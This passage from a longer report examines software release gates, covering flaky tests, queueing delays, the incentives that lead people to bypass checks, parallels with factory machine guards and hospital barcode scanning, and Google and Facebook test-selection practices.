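The improvements for developers are probably real, but they don't show that the gates became better at catching faults. These systems reduce failed builds by hiding failures or removing tests, so the number of failed builds can fall even when the gates catch fewer faults.

The missing figure is the number of real faults that got through. Google (2016) acknowledged in the comments under Micco's post that it kept no accurate count of flaky tests that were masking bugs. Slack found no measurable increase in customer-reported defects for its web application when flakiness per code change fell by more than 90%. This is the right kind of evidence, although customers don't report every fault and a small increase would be hard to detect.

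One part of Uber took the opposite approach. In *Testing at Uber*, Tsui and Liu (2024) describe a policy of exempting all tests from being disabled and paging people about broken tests as urgently as about a live incident. They report that the most severe incidents at Uber Eats, the food-delivery service, fell to zero. The company also did other work to make its systems easier to test, and severe incidents are rare enough that luck may have played a part. Still, it is a useful counterexample to the idea that a large company must quarantine flaky tests, though the policy depends on people being willing to repair a test whenever they are paged.

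### Removing the causes

Quarantine limits the damage from a flaky check, but somebody still has to fix the check. Ziftci and Cavalcanti built a tool at Google to locate the code responsible. It runs a flaky test 50 times and records which lines execute each time. It then compares each failing run with the most similar passing run and reports where they first diverge. For example, if only the failing run enters the code that handles a timeout, the developer can start looking there.

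To evaluate the tool, two developers from other teams read its reports on 83 flaky tests that Google had already repaired, and predicted each repair. In 68 cases (82%), the actual repair matched at least one of their predictions. The reports pointed to the exact lines to change in only about half of the cases, and to related code in the rest of the 68. The tool skips tests that rarely flake, because 50 runs might contain no failure to compare. It therefore doesn't help with the rare flakes that add up in a gate with hundreds of checks.

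Google also showed developers the reports during code review. It issued 8,182 notifications across 428 projects, and developers looked at a report 501 times. They hardly ever marked one as unhelpful, so the main obstacle was that most people didn't open the reports, rather than the tool's accuracy.

Teams can prevent much flakiness by making tests hermetic, which means running them with no outside dependencies. A hermetic test of a payment page starts its own copy of the payment service on the test machine, so a problem with the bank's server can't make it fail. Tannenbaum notes that some variation remains from clocks, random numbers and the order in which operations finish. The copies also take work to maintain, and a simplified copy may not behave like the real service. If the bank changes the format of its replies, the hermetic test will keep passing while real payments fail, so the team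 still needs some tests against the real service, probably outside the blocking set.

Many flaky tests share a cause. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) used records of 10,000 test runs for each of 24 Java projects, which contained 810 flaky tests. They grouped tests that tended to fail in the same runs, measuring the overlap between two tests as the number of runs in which both failed divided by the number in which at least one failed. Of the flaky tests, 606 (75%) belonged to clusters, which averaged 13.5 tests each.

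The 75% figure mostly reflects a few large projects. Only 10 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had any clusters, and five large projects contributed 526 of the 606 clustered tests. One of those five had a cluster of 113 tests. If a project like that files a separate ticket for each flaky test, 113 people may investigate the same fault.

Network trouble contributed to 25 of the 45 clusters, and unstable outside services or libraries to 14. The researchers most often proposed checking that the outside system is available before using it, a remedy they suggested for 20 clusters. They had no suggestion for 14 clusters, and their proposals are informed guesses because they weren't familiar with the projects. A gate that checks availability first can also report an inconclusive result when the server is down, instead of 113 failures.

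### Testing the gate itself

A gate with no false alarms may have stopped detecting anything. To test this directly, an engineer can take a version known to be good, add a fault the gate should catch, such as a broken permission check, and run the gate. If the gate passes the broken version, the team knows to repair the gate before a real fault arrives. The team has to keep these broken versions well away from the release process, and running them takes machine time.

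Software researchers plant faults on a large scale by automatically making small changes to a program, called mutants. Alshammari and colleagues used mutants to obtain real failures from 498 flaky tests and compared these with the tests' flaky failures, to find out whether a developer can recognise a flaky failure by its resemblance to earlier ones. The method worked extremely well in some projects and not at all in others, so a team would have to try it on planted faults in its own code before relying on it.

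Alshammari and colleagues counted a mutant's failure as real only if it recurred in 20 reruns, to exclude flaky failures. That makes sense for their purpose, but a team testing its own gate should also plant intermittent faults, because reruns hide them. Even a gate that catches 30 out of 30 planted faults could still be missing up to about 10% of such faults (at 95% confidence), and real faults are often subtler.

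Faults found after release provide a second test of the gate, because the team can check whether a relevant check existed for each one and what happened to it. If no check existed, someone should write one. If the check was in quarantine, the replacement coverage missed the fault. If it ran and passed, it needs repair. If it failed and somebody cleared the failure, the rerun or dismissal rule is too loose. The count of these faults will always be incomplete, because some go unnoticed.

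Organisations can also cap the rate of false alarms. Google does this for static analysis tools, which look for faults in code without running it. According to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*, a new check must produce less than 10% "effective false positives", meaning warnings that a developer sees and doesn't act on. A warning about a real fault counts if the developer did nothing because they didn't understand it. The blog post *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (dimvar, 2019), written by someone who worked on one of Google's programming tools, also gives 10% as typical there and reports that the makers of another analysis tool aim for less than 20%.

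Google's ceiling applies to the share of warnings that are false, not the share of sound candidates that are wrongly flagged, so it is stricter than it looks. In the earlier example with 1% bad candidates, only the gate with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would meet it. If that gate had 200 independent checks, each could raise a false alarm only about once in 200,000 runs, which few test suites could achieve. A team might reasonably accept a higher share of false alarms from a check for a disastrous fault, as long as staff still investigate every failure.

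A ceiling is useful only if someone acts on the checks that exceed it. Google's developers can mark a warning as not useful, and the teams responsible then improve or remove unhelpful checks. If a check finds a real fault but developers misunderstand the warning, a clearer message is better than removal. According to Reid, in *Lessons from building static analysis tools at Google*, false positives contributed to the failure of an earlier Google tool, as did a feature that let individuals customise their own warnings. Reid also says that before Google switches on a check that can stop a build, a dedicated team has to repair the existing violations across the whole codebase, so that developers don't begin by seeing failures they didn't cause.

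## How delay makes a gate worth bypassing

Even a gate that never raised a false alarm would make people wait. The wait is often much longer than the tests take to run, because a release candidate has to wait for the slowest check and for its turn on a machine. The person waiting can usually see the harm the delay does, but the gate offers a small chance of avoiding a fault, and most of that benefit may go to somebody else.

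### Where the wait comes from

Suppose a gate runs 100 checks in parallel, and each check finishes within five minutes 99% of the time and takes an hour the other 1%. All 100 finish within five minutes in only 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the release candidate waits an hour in the other 63%.

Speeding up the normal runs hardly helps. Cutting each check from five minutes to two and a half would shorten the gate by the same amount, but only in the 37% of cases where no check was slow. For the whole gate to be slow only once in 100 runs, each check would have to be slow only about once in 10,000. These figures assume that checks are slow independently. If they are slow because they all use the same overloaded database, their slow runs coincide and the gate is slow less often.

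Candidates also queue. The simplest model of a queue has one machine, candidates that arrive at random, and running times that vary a lot around their average. In that model,

average time from arrival to result = average running time / (1 − utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the time that the machine is busy. For a gate that takes five minutes to run on average, this gives:

| Utilisation | Average wait, including the run | p95 |
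|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 90% | 50 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 95% | 100 minutes | 5 hours |

Raising machine utilisation from 80% to 95% takes only 19% more candidates, but it quadruples the wait. Yet a machine that stands idle a fifth of the time looks like waste to whoever pays for it. *Build Optimization*, a 2025 literature review, cites an estimate that continuous integration costs Google and Mozilla millions of dollars, so companies have a real incentive to keep the machines busy.

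The simple formula overstates the wait for many automated gates. If every run took exactly five minutes, the average wait at 95% utilisation would be about 53 minutes rather than 100. If instead ten machines served one shared queue, the average would be about 13 minutes. But a gate that depends on one specialist laboratory or one review panel is much closer to the single machine in the model.

Reruns lengthen the queue for everyone. If one run in ten needs repeating on the machine at 80% utilisation, utilisation rises to 88% and the average wait goes from 25 minutes to about 42, even for candidates that pass the first time. A candidate that needs two runs waits about 83 minutes in total. Busy machines can also make tests time out, which causes more reruns. Flaky tests therefore cause delay as well as false alarms, and fixing them may speed up the gate without any new machines.

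Google has had this problem despite its resources. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad et al., 2025) reports that growing demand for tests has lengthened the company's testing cycles and raised its machine costs. With a longer cycle after the merge, Google discovers broken code later.

### More code for the same reviewers

AI coding tools increase the number of changes that reach a gate, and human reviewers are harder to add than machines. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The data cover 196,212 pull requests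 by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more active developers by then, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

In the simple queue, doubling a reviewer's load from 40% to 80% of her available time triples the average wait. If she was already at 50%, doubling her load takes up all her time and the queue keeps growing. Each change may also need more attention than before. He et al. found that pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author, after allowing for size. They found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that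 found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

According to He and colleagues, reviewers did not get faster, so the company kept up by routing work around human review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Since the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number with no human review grew roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11). Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval. This exempts a class of changes from human review, so no individual engineer has to bypass it.

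Human reviews also became less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading.

This decision may have been reasonable. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-authored changes. These crude measures would miss many security faults and outages. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so a typical company has probably seen a smaller increase in load.

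Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code from 224 organisations. A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors described as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

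On GitHub more broadly, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing that does happen. People who count reviews as a sign of human oversight will therefore overestimate it.

### Who pays for the wait

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An engineer has a release candidate and can either wait for the gate or skip it.

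- Each hour of waiting costs her $100 in lost work.
- As in the earlier example, 1% of candidates are bad and the gate catches 90% of those. If she skips it, she releases a fault that the gate would have caught 0.9% of the time.
- Such a fault costs $50,000. She bears 10% of this herself, through a night of repairs and an unpleasant meeting. Customers and colleagues bear the rest.

Waiting avoids an average loss of $450 (0.009 × $50,000) for everyone combined, which is worth a delay of up to four and a half hours. Her share of that loss is $45, which is worth only 27 minutes. If the wait falls between those two limits, skipping the gate benefits her but leaves the group as a whole worse off.

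With c for the cost of an hour, s for her share of the damage, H for the total damage, and p and d as before for the share of bad candidates and the share of those caught, the longest wait that is worthwhile for her is

s·p·d·H / c

and the longest that is worthwhile for everyone is the same without the s.

With the five-minute gate from the table, about 7% of waits exceed 27 minutes when the machine is 50% busy, 34% when it is 80% busy, and 76% when it is 95% busy. The tests, the risk and the engineer are the same in each case, but at 95% the queue is long enough that she would usually do better by skipping the gate.

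False alarms have a similar effect. If the gate wrongly stops 10% of sound candidates and each case takes three hours to clear up, the false alarms add about 18 minutes to the average release. A gate that runs in ten minutes then delays her by 28 minutes on average, just over her limit. A team that looks only at running time would not understand why people avoid the gate.

As a team's code gets better, its members have less reason to wait for the gate. If only 0.1% of candidates are bad, the engineer's limit drops from 27 minutes to less than three. She may also conclude from experience that skipping the gate is harmless, because even at the original fault rate, someone who skips it fifty times has a 64% chance of never releasing a fault that it would have caught.

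The two interests diverge most for the worst faults. If a fault would cost $50 million, waiting up to 4,500 hours, or about six months, would be worthwhile for everyone together. But if the most the engineer can lose is her job, worth perhaps $200,000 to her, waiting is worthwhile for her only up to 18 hours. The same reasoning applies to a company whose product could do more damage to outsiders than the company would ever have to pay for.

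An hour's delay also matters much more on the afternoon before a trade fair than on an ordinary Tuesday, and launch deadlines at AI developers have the same effect on a larger scale. Sometimes the release candidate is a repair, and each hour of waiting leaves customers exposed to the fault for another hour, so skipping a slow test can be the right decision for everyone. According to an article in ACM Queue, a slow release process adds risk because swift responses matter most when software in use has a serious bug.

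An organisation can either shorten the wait or make the gate harder to skip. In the example, requiring the engineer to spend half an hour on a form before skipping the gate would raise her limit from 27 to 57 minutes, but she would still fill in the form to skip a gate that takes five hours.

People don't work this out in dollars. Many would wait out of professional pride, or because their colleagues would think badly of them if they didn't. Others skip a check because everyone around them does. The model is mainly useful for predicting the direction of the effects. Other industries have better evidence on those than software does.

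### Guards on factory machines

A machine guard, like a safety gate, stops work until a condition is met, usually that a door is closed. Workers can defeat it by bridging its switch or removing it. If a press jams several times an hour and the operator has to stop it and open the door each time, bridging the switch saves a lot of work.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied how often this happens in German metalworking companies. They used a short questionnaire completed by 940 people and detailed records of 202 defeated guards that inspectors found in plants. Their best-known result is a figure of about 37%, but accounts differ on what it counts. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, said in a press release that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines are affected. The full report applies the figure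 to protective devices, which is what the questionnaire asked about.

*Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports an average estimate that workers have defeated 37% of protective devices, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The figure comes from respondents' estimates, not from inspections of a random sample of machines. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other people from the companies attending training courses. Safety specialists who worked in the plants gave a lower estimate, just under a third. The share of machines with a defeated device could be quite different, since one machine may have several devices.

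The questionnaire also included an open question about reasons. Time-related reasons made up 43% of the answers: saving time or working faster (22%), pressure of time or performance (14%), and increasing production (7%). The answers were mostly experts' explanations of what other people do, so they are weaker evidence than the operators' own reasons would be.

Lüken and colleagues report that a restricted view of the work was also an important reason for defeating guards, and that some machines couldn't be set up or maintained with the guard in place. Operators rated the danger from a defeated guard significantly lower than inspectors did, and in many cases they got their work done faster and suffered no consequences for defeating it.

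A machine operator who bypasses a guard risks his own hand, unlike the engineer in the model. Operators do it anyway, which suggests that people will skip a safeguard even when they bear much of the risk, if they underestimate it. Making engineers personally responsible for faults may therefore change less than the model implies.

The insurers asked about tampering again between 2020 and 2022, in an online survey of 839 people, most of them safety specialists. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* ("current figures on tampering") reports their average estimate that 27.2% of machines were tampered with, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. This can't show a decline from 37%, because it counts machines instead of devices and covers more industries. However, 57% of respondents thought there was less tampering than ten years before.

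The more useful result concerns the type of guard:

| Type of guard | Respondents who said workers defeat it often or constantly |
|---|---|
| Movable, such as a door with a switch | 45.4% |
| Fixed, such as a fence or casing | 32.1% |
| No physical barrier, such as a light barrier or pressure mat | 14.9% |

DGUV explains that workers usually find guards without a physical barrier less disruptive. The 2006 study also found that workers rarely defeated light curtains and laser scanners, which stop the machine when someone reaches or steps into the danger area. This supports the idea that people leave a safeguard alone if it doesn't get in their way. But it may also be harder to defeat a laser scanner than to tape down a switch, and neither survey separates the two explanations.

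The task seems to matter too. In the survey, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults among the tasks for which workers most often defeat guards, and 52.1% named setting up the machine. In both tasks, the worker often needs to see the machine move while the guard is open.

A light curtain can also be a nuisance if it is in the wrong place. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a checklist of 72 possible incentives for bypassing guards, which safety staff tried out at four companies. On one wrapping machine, they rated the probability that workers would bypass the light curtain as high during wrapping, where it slowed production, but moderate during cleaning. On another machine, which workers could monitor from outside its enclosure, they found no incentive to bypass and rated the probability low. These ratings are judgements,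 not observed bypasses, but they suggest that whether a safeguard is a nuisance depends on the job as much as on the device. The checklist includes false alarms as well as slow guards, so unreliability and delay, the two reasons people bypass software gates, both have counterparts in factories.

Apfeld, who co-wrote the 2006 study, argues in KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) that manufacturers should first design machines that give workers little reason to defeat the guards, and only then make guards harder to defeat and detect defeated ones. KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work. The surveys don't test this expert advice, but it fits the finding that half of the respondents in the later survey knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the tampering. A rule against bypassing doesn't achieve much if the people who should enforce it also want the output.

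### Barcode scanning in hospitals

Hospitals provide better data, because researchers have watched people work there instead of asking them for estimates. In many hospitals, a nurse has to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine before giving it. The computer compares both with the prescription and warns the nurse if they don't match.

van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, analysed observations from four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. Three trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses on their medication rounds. The nurses knew that someone was observing them, but not exactly what the students were recording. The students then compared what they had seen with the hospital's procedures.

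A study of 272 nurses recorded 5,793 cases in which a nurse gave a patient a medicine. In 3,633 cases (62.7%), the nurse used at least one workaround, meaning an informal departure from the normal procedure. The most common kind, at 36%, was procedural, such as not scanning at all. Another 28% concerned the patient's barcode, such as when the patient had no wristband, and 11% concerned the medicine, such as when a nurse scanned medicines for several patients at once or ignored a warning.

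Workload had the strongest association with workarounds. On wards with six or more patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high as on wards with five or fewer (95% confidence interval 2.90 to 10.83). Because these are odds rather than probabilities, if nurses with the lighter load used workarounds 50% of the time, the ratio would mean 85% for nurses with the heavier load. The odds were also 3.6 times as high on the late evening round as on the early morning one.

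This fits the idea that people skip checks when their time is more valuable, but the study can't prove it. The average number of patients per nurse ranged from four in one hospital to seven in another, so the ratio may partly reflect other differences between the hospitals. The number of medicines per patient made no significant difference, which is slightly surprising if scanning time is the main cause. And a nurse whose patient has no wristband has nothing to scan, so isn't choosing to save time.

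Nurses' experience made no significant difference either, so the workarounds were probably not just beginners' mistakes. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013), a review of 58 studies, lists group norms and the wish to appear competent among the influences, along with problems in the work itself. Workarounds sometimes help nurses look after patients when the official procedure doesn't fit the situation. They can also defeat the purpose of the check, and van der Veen and colleagues found in an earlier analysis of the Dutch data that workarounds were associated with medication errors.

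### What is different about a model release

A developer may have to wait for the tests that run before each code change several times a day, just as nurses scan medicines and workers open machine guards many times in a shift. When a check is this frequent, a one-minute delay adds up quickly, and a shortcut that works becomes a habit.

An AI developer releases major models far less often than a nurse gives out tablets, and it can set aside several weeks to test each one. Many people take part in the decision to release, and a delay may cost the company a great deal of money at once. Habit is likely to matter less than in a hospital, while pressure from a manager or a competitor's launch may matter more. The figures of 37% and 62.7% therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI developers skip evaluations. The causes are more likely to apply, since a long wait is also a burden for someone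 who wants to release a model. The comparison is closest for automated evaluations that a developer runs on many checkpoints during training.

### How long developers will wait

Many software teams limit how long their tests or builds may take, often to ten or fifteen minutes. In *The Most Important Developer Productivity Metric*, the software company Honeycomb describes trying to keep its builds under 15 minutes and acting when they go over. This is the company's own rule, which it doesn't present as a research finding.

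In *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 4* (2023), Google researchers Jaspan and Green tracked how long developers stayed on a task during a build and how long they took to return to it afterwards. They expected to find a number of seconds beyond which developers' attention wandered. They found no such number, according to DX's *build times and developer productivity*, a detailed summary of the paper. Every reduction in build time made developers more likely to stay on task, although longer builds needed proportionally larger reductions.

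This fits the incentive model reasonably well. If people's patience depends on what else they could be doing and how risky the change seems, some will give up after two minutes and others after an hour. The share who give up then rises gradually with the wait, with no single threshold. This research gives no special support to a ten-minute limit, though it may still be practical when a team has to decide which tests to keep in the gate.

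Jaspan and Green also asked developers at the start of a build how long they expected it to take and what they would do in the meantime. Developers planned around their expectations, which were often wrong. A developer who expects an hour may go to lunch when the build takes only five minutes, and one who expects three minutes may start a small task and then keep checking on a build that takes forty. According to DX, they concluded that a company can help developers by making build times more consistent or showing an estimate, even if it can't make builds faster.

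In the third part of the research, an experiment, Google gave 15% of its developers faster build machines without telling them. The improvement was only a few seconds for the median developer, but the group reported slightly higher productivity and more satisfaction with build times than other developers. Their behaviour did not change for two months. In the third month, they began to run about one more build a week and completed small and medium-sized changes faster, with 11% less active working time. The effect persisted through a two-month extension of the experiment.

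People took time to change their behaviour, so a team that halves a slow gate's waiting time and sees just as many bypasses a month later may conclude too early that speed was not the problem. Telling people about the improvement might help, since they can't adjust to a change they haven't noticed.

None of this measures bypassing directly. Jaspan and Green studied whether developers stayed on task and how much they got done, and a developer who gets distracted during a slow build will usually still wait for the result. Their work is good evidence that even small delays affect people and that unpredictable ones make planning harder. The inference that delays also lead people to skip the gate is based on the incentive model and on the experience of factories and hospitals.

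## Keeping the blocking gate small and fast

If delay leads people to bypass a gate, a team can shorten the delay by blocking on fewer checks or by finishing the same checks sooner. It first has to measure the whole wait, because the running time in a test log can be a small part of it.

### Measuring the wait that people experience

A gate's duration should be measured from when someone requests a result to when they have one they can act on. That includes queueing, running, reruns and triage (working out what a failure means).

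Suppose ten release candidates take 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 95 and 240 minutes to get a usable verdict. The median is 12 minutes, but two of the waits far exceed 27 minutes, the point after which the engineer in the earlier example no longer gained from waiting. If she releases once a day, she has a reason to skip the gate about once a week.

Splitting the wait into stages shows what went wrong (all times in minutes):

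| Run | Queue | Running time | Reruns | Triage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical run | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| The second slowest | 85 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| The slowest | 5 | 10 | 25 | 200 | 240 |

The checks took ten minutes in all three cases, so a chart of running times would show no problem, and faster checks would hardly help. The 95-minute run was delayed because there weren't enough machines, and the 240-minute run because nobody was free to read the failure.

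A team should therefore report the p50, p95 and p99 for each stage and for the total. It can't get the total's p95 by adding the stages' p95s, because a slow queue and a slow triage rarely delay the same candidate. A team needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one slower than the p99, so a team with ten runs a week would do better to look at its slowest runs one by one.

Wait-time statistics should also include cancelled runs. If an engineer gives up after 40 minutes, cancels the run and releases anyway, that run should count as a wait of at least 40 minutes. Many systems drop such runs, so the reported tail of wait times gets shorter as more people bypass the gate.

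Developers at Google could wait much longer for the results of post-merge tests than the tests took to run. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) explains that the company could not test every change separately, so it tested them in batches, about every 45 minutes at busy times. A developer whose test took seconds still had to wait for a batch. With machine failures and other breakdowns, the paper reports delays of up to nine hours.

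Teams can shorten triage without making any test faster. The end-to-end tests for Takeout, Google's data-download service, covered more than 90 products and wrote all their failures into one log. According to Tannenbaum, the team rebuilt the report to show each test as red or green, with a link to the relevant log entries. Afterwards, other teams needed 35% less help from Takeout's engineers with failed tests.

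### A budget for the gate's time

A time budget limits how long a release candidate waits at the gate. The budget needs an owner and a target percentile, such as a usable verdict within 20 minutes for 95% of candidates and within an hour for 99%. It also needs a rule that a new check must fit within the budget or replace an existing one. Without that rule, gates tend to grow, because teams often add checks after incidents, when everyone agrees they are needed, but no similar event prompts teams to remove them.

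When checks run in parallel, adding one mainly makes the gate more likely to run late. For a gate of 25 independent checks to finish within 20 minutes in 95% of runs, each check can exceed 20 minutes in only about 0.2% of its runs. A new check that exceeds the limit in 1% of its runs uses as much of the gate's 5% allowance for late runs as five of the others. Its author can make its running time more predictable, or the budget's owner can move other checks out of the gate.

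A check removed from the blocking gate can still run after the merge, or as an advisory check. The gate's owner needs authority over checks that other teams wrote, because otherwise they can only report that the gate is too slow. Slow checks that have caught little are the natural candidates for removal, but a check for a rare disaster may catch nothing in five years and still be worth keeping. Planting a fault now and then is a better way to test whether such a check works than counting what it has caught.

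No research establishes the right time limit for a blocking gate. Jaspan and Green found no point at which Google's developers suddenly lost patience with a build, so a team has to compare its own bypasses with the waits that came before them. Time budgets are practitioners' advice, based on sound reasoning rather than a measured effect on bypassing.

### Which checks should block

Google's rule of thumb for checks before a merge is "only fast, reliable ones". Tannenbaum acknowledges that some faults will get past these checks, so the team has to catch them after the merge and accept some rollbacks. Google engineers can undo any change with two clicks, and an automated system rolls back changes that break at least ten test targets (Google's unit for a test or group of tests). Even so, Kondareddy and colleagues write that an automatic rollback can take from 30 minutes to several hours after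 the first failure, during which other developers are building on broken code.

The rule works for merges because merged code hasn't reached users yet, so applying it unchanged to releases would be a mistake. A slow test that runs after the merge can still block the release if the team builds release candidates only from code that has passed it, as most Google teams do. Developers can then merge without waiting for the test, and the test still protects users.

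Some large tests are fast and reliable enough to block a merge. Tannenbaum mentions DisplayAds, a Google team whose tests start about 400 servers from scratch before every merge. Most teams would find that too expensive.

The table below extends the rule to the whole release. It is a suggestion, and nobody has tested it as a scheme.

| Severity of the fault | Can the team undo it? | Is the check reliable? | Run time | What to do |
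|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Yes | Either | Either | Advisory check |
| Serious | Yes | Yes | Fast | Block the merge |
| Serious | Yes | Yes | Slow | Run after the merge and block the release |
| Serious | Yes | No | Either | Quarantine it, repair it, and watch the canary more closely |
| Severe | No | Yes | Fast | Block the merge and the release |
| Severe | No | Yes | Slow | Block the release and start early |
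| Severe | No | No | Either | Block the release, have a person read every failure, and repair it first |

Reversibility is the easiest column to get wrong. A rollback restores the old program, but it doesn't undo what the new one has already done. If a new version shows the wrong prices for ten minutes, a rollback and some refunds will mostly put things right. But if it sends customers' medical letters to the wrong addresses, a rollback only stops more letters from going out.

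### Slow checks for harm that nobody can undo

A check for irreversible harm can't move to a stage after the harm. If it is slow, it has to start earlier.

Suppose a new version of a program reorganises its customer database, and a mistake could destroy records. The only convincing test runs the change on a full copy of the data, which takes 36 hours. If the team starts the test on Thursday evening for a release at noon on Friday, somebody will have to choose between the test and the release date. The latest sensible start is noon on Tuesday, which leaves 72 hours, enough to repeat the whole test once if the first run breaks down.

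On Tuesday the rest of the program may be unfinished, so the test can't cover the exact release candidate. The team can finish the database code first and freeze it, then run a short check on Friday to confirm that the database code in the candidate is identical. If somebody has changed it, the 36-hour result no longer applies and the release date has to move. This approach needs a clean separation between the database code and everything else, which some products don't have.

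Google does something similar on a large scale with tests it used to run too often. Its data centres use both x86 and Arm processors, and running every test on both each time would roughly double the work. *Taming the Variants* (Henderson, Azad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each test on at least one kind of processor in the frequent test cycles. It runs the skipped combinations during the release process, before the new version reaches users. For projects on Google's managed release platform, which typically release once per working day, this happens just before the release.

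The change cut machine costs by about 25% across some 44,000 projects. The median time between updates of a project's status fell from 88.5 to 75.1 minutes, and the 90th percentile fell from 200.8 to 176.6. Google changed other parts of the system in the same period, so the new schedule may not be the only cause of the speedup. Tests at the late stage failed less than 0.1% of the time.

In exchange for the saving, about four more breakages a day took over 12 hours to detect. The median detection time didn't change, so a team that watched only the median would have concluded that the saving had no downside.

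### Running the same checks sooner

Running checks in parallel is the least risky way to shorten a gate, because it doesn't remove any. The gate still takes at least as long as its longest check. If ten checks take 60 minutes in total and the longest takes 20, three machines could finish them in 20 minutes, but a fourth won't help until someone splits up the longest check. Parallel checks can also interfere with one another and make the gate flaky. For example, two tests that write to the same database may each pass alone but fail when they run together.

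Caching means storing a result and reusing it until something relevant changes. Google's release system used to rerun tests that the company's main test system had already completed on the same code. It now reuses those results, and Henderson and colleagues point out that this also gives flaky tests fewer chances to block a release.

It is hard to know that nothing relevant has changed. Kondareddy and colleagues describe a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) that occasionally produces a faulty file without reporting an error. The build system stores the file, and later builds, including immediate reruns, fail because they use the stored copy. The same build may succeed in another data centre. A wrong pass can persist in a cache in the same way, but nobody has a reason to investigate it.

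Some teams also record another service's replies and replay them in tests. Like other hermetic tests, these can keep passing after the real service has changed. Tannenbaum warns that refreshing the recordings more often makes tests start failing over differences that don't matter. It seems wise to run any check for a severe fault at least once without a cache before release.

### Running only the tests near a change

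Most tests have nothing to do with a given change. Memon and colleagues examined a month of Google's records from early 2016, covering 5.5 million test targets that code changes could have affected. Only about 63,000 ever failed. After they removed flaky ones, 1.23% of the targets had detected a developer breaking or fixing something.

The study measured how many steps separated each test from the changed code. For example, if a payment page uses a currency library that uses a date library, a test that uses the payment page directly is three steps from the date library. Tests more than ten steps away hardly ever detected a breakage. In a simulation, running only tests within ten steps saved 42% of computing resources, and running only those within six steps saved 55%, without missing a breakage or a fix in either case.

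The result for six steps is surprising because most of the tests that detected a real breakage or fix in the full data were between five and ten steps away. The simulation seems to have covered only a small part of the month, so other teams shouldn't expect to find a limit that misses nothing. Memon and colleagues say that the number ten may not apply to other companies, or even to other groups at Google.

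Distance in the code also misses connections that exist only while programs are running. Tannenbaum describes a security update to a streaming system that Takeout uses. After the update went live, Takeout could no longer decrypt some archives. The two systems communicate over a network, so a tool that looks only at build dependencies could easily treat them as unrelated.

### Letting a model choose the tests

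A model trained on past results can also predict which tests are likely to fail for a given change. Facebook's engineering post *Predictive test selection* describes such a system, which had been choosing tests for more than a year. It halved the cost of test machines while still reporting to developers more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes.

The second percentage is higher presumably because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to reveal it. But a specialised safety check may be the only test that catches a fault. If the model skipped such checks as often as it skips other failing tests, up to 5% of these faults would get past the selected tests, compared with fewer than 0.1% of faulty changes in general. Facebook limits the damage by running all the tests before code goes from the shared codebase to users, so the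 model affects only how soon developers learn of a fault.

Google uses models before and after the merge. In a 2018 blog post about skipping tests before a merge, Google measured the share of failing tests its system ran and the share of passing tests it skipped. Raising one share lowers the other, so somebody has to decide how many faults to let through in exchange for speed.

Kondareddy and colleagues trained a model to select tests to run after the merge. Roughly every 20 minutes, it picks the targets most likely to be newly broken. Running a quarter of the targets this way found 85% of the changes that broke something. A random quarter found 56%, so the model's advantage is smaller than the 85% alone suggests. Random selection does this well because a change can break several tests. If it breaks three, a random quarter has a 58% chance of including at least one. The researchers estimate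 that the faster cycles reduce the median time to detect a breakage from 107 minutes to 37. Google still runs the full set afterwards, so breakages the model misses are found later.

Google's results and training method both suggest caution in using the model for safety checks. The model was better at finding changes that broke ten or more targets than changes that broke fewer. The engineers excluded changes that broke only a few targets from the training data because many of those labels were wrong. The model therefore learned least about cases where only one specialised check fails.

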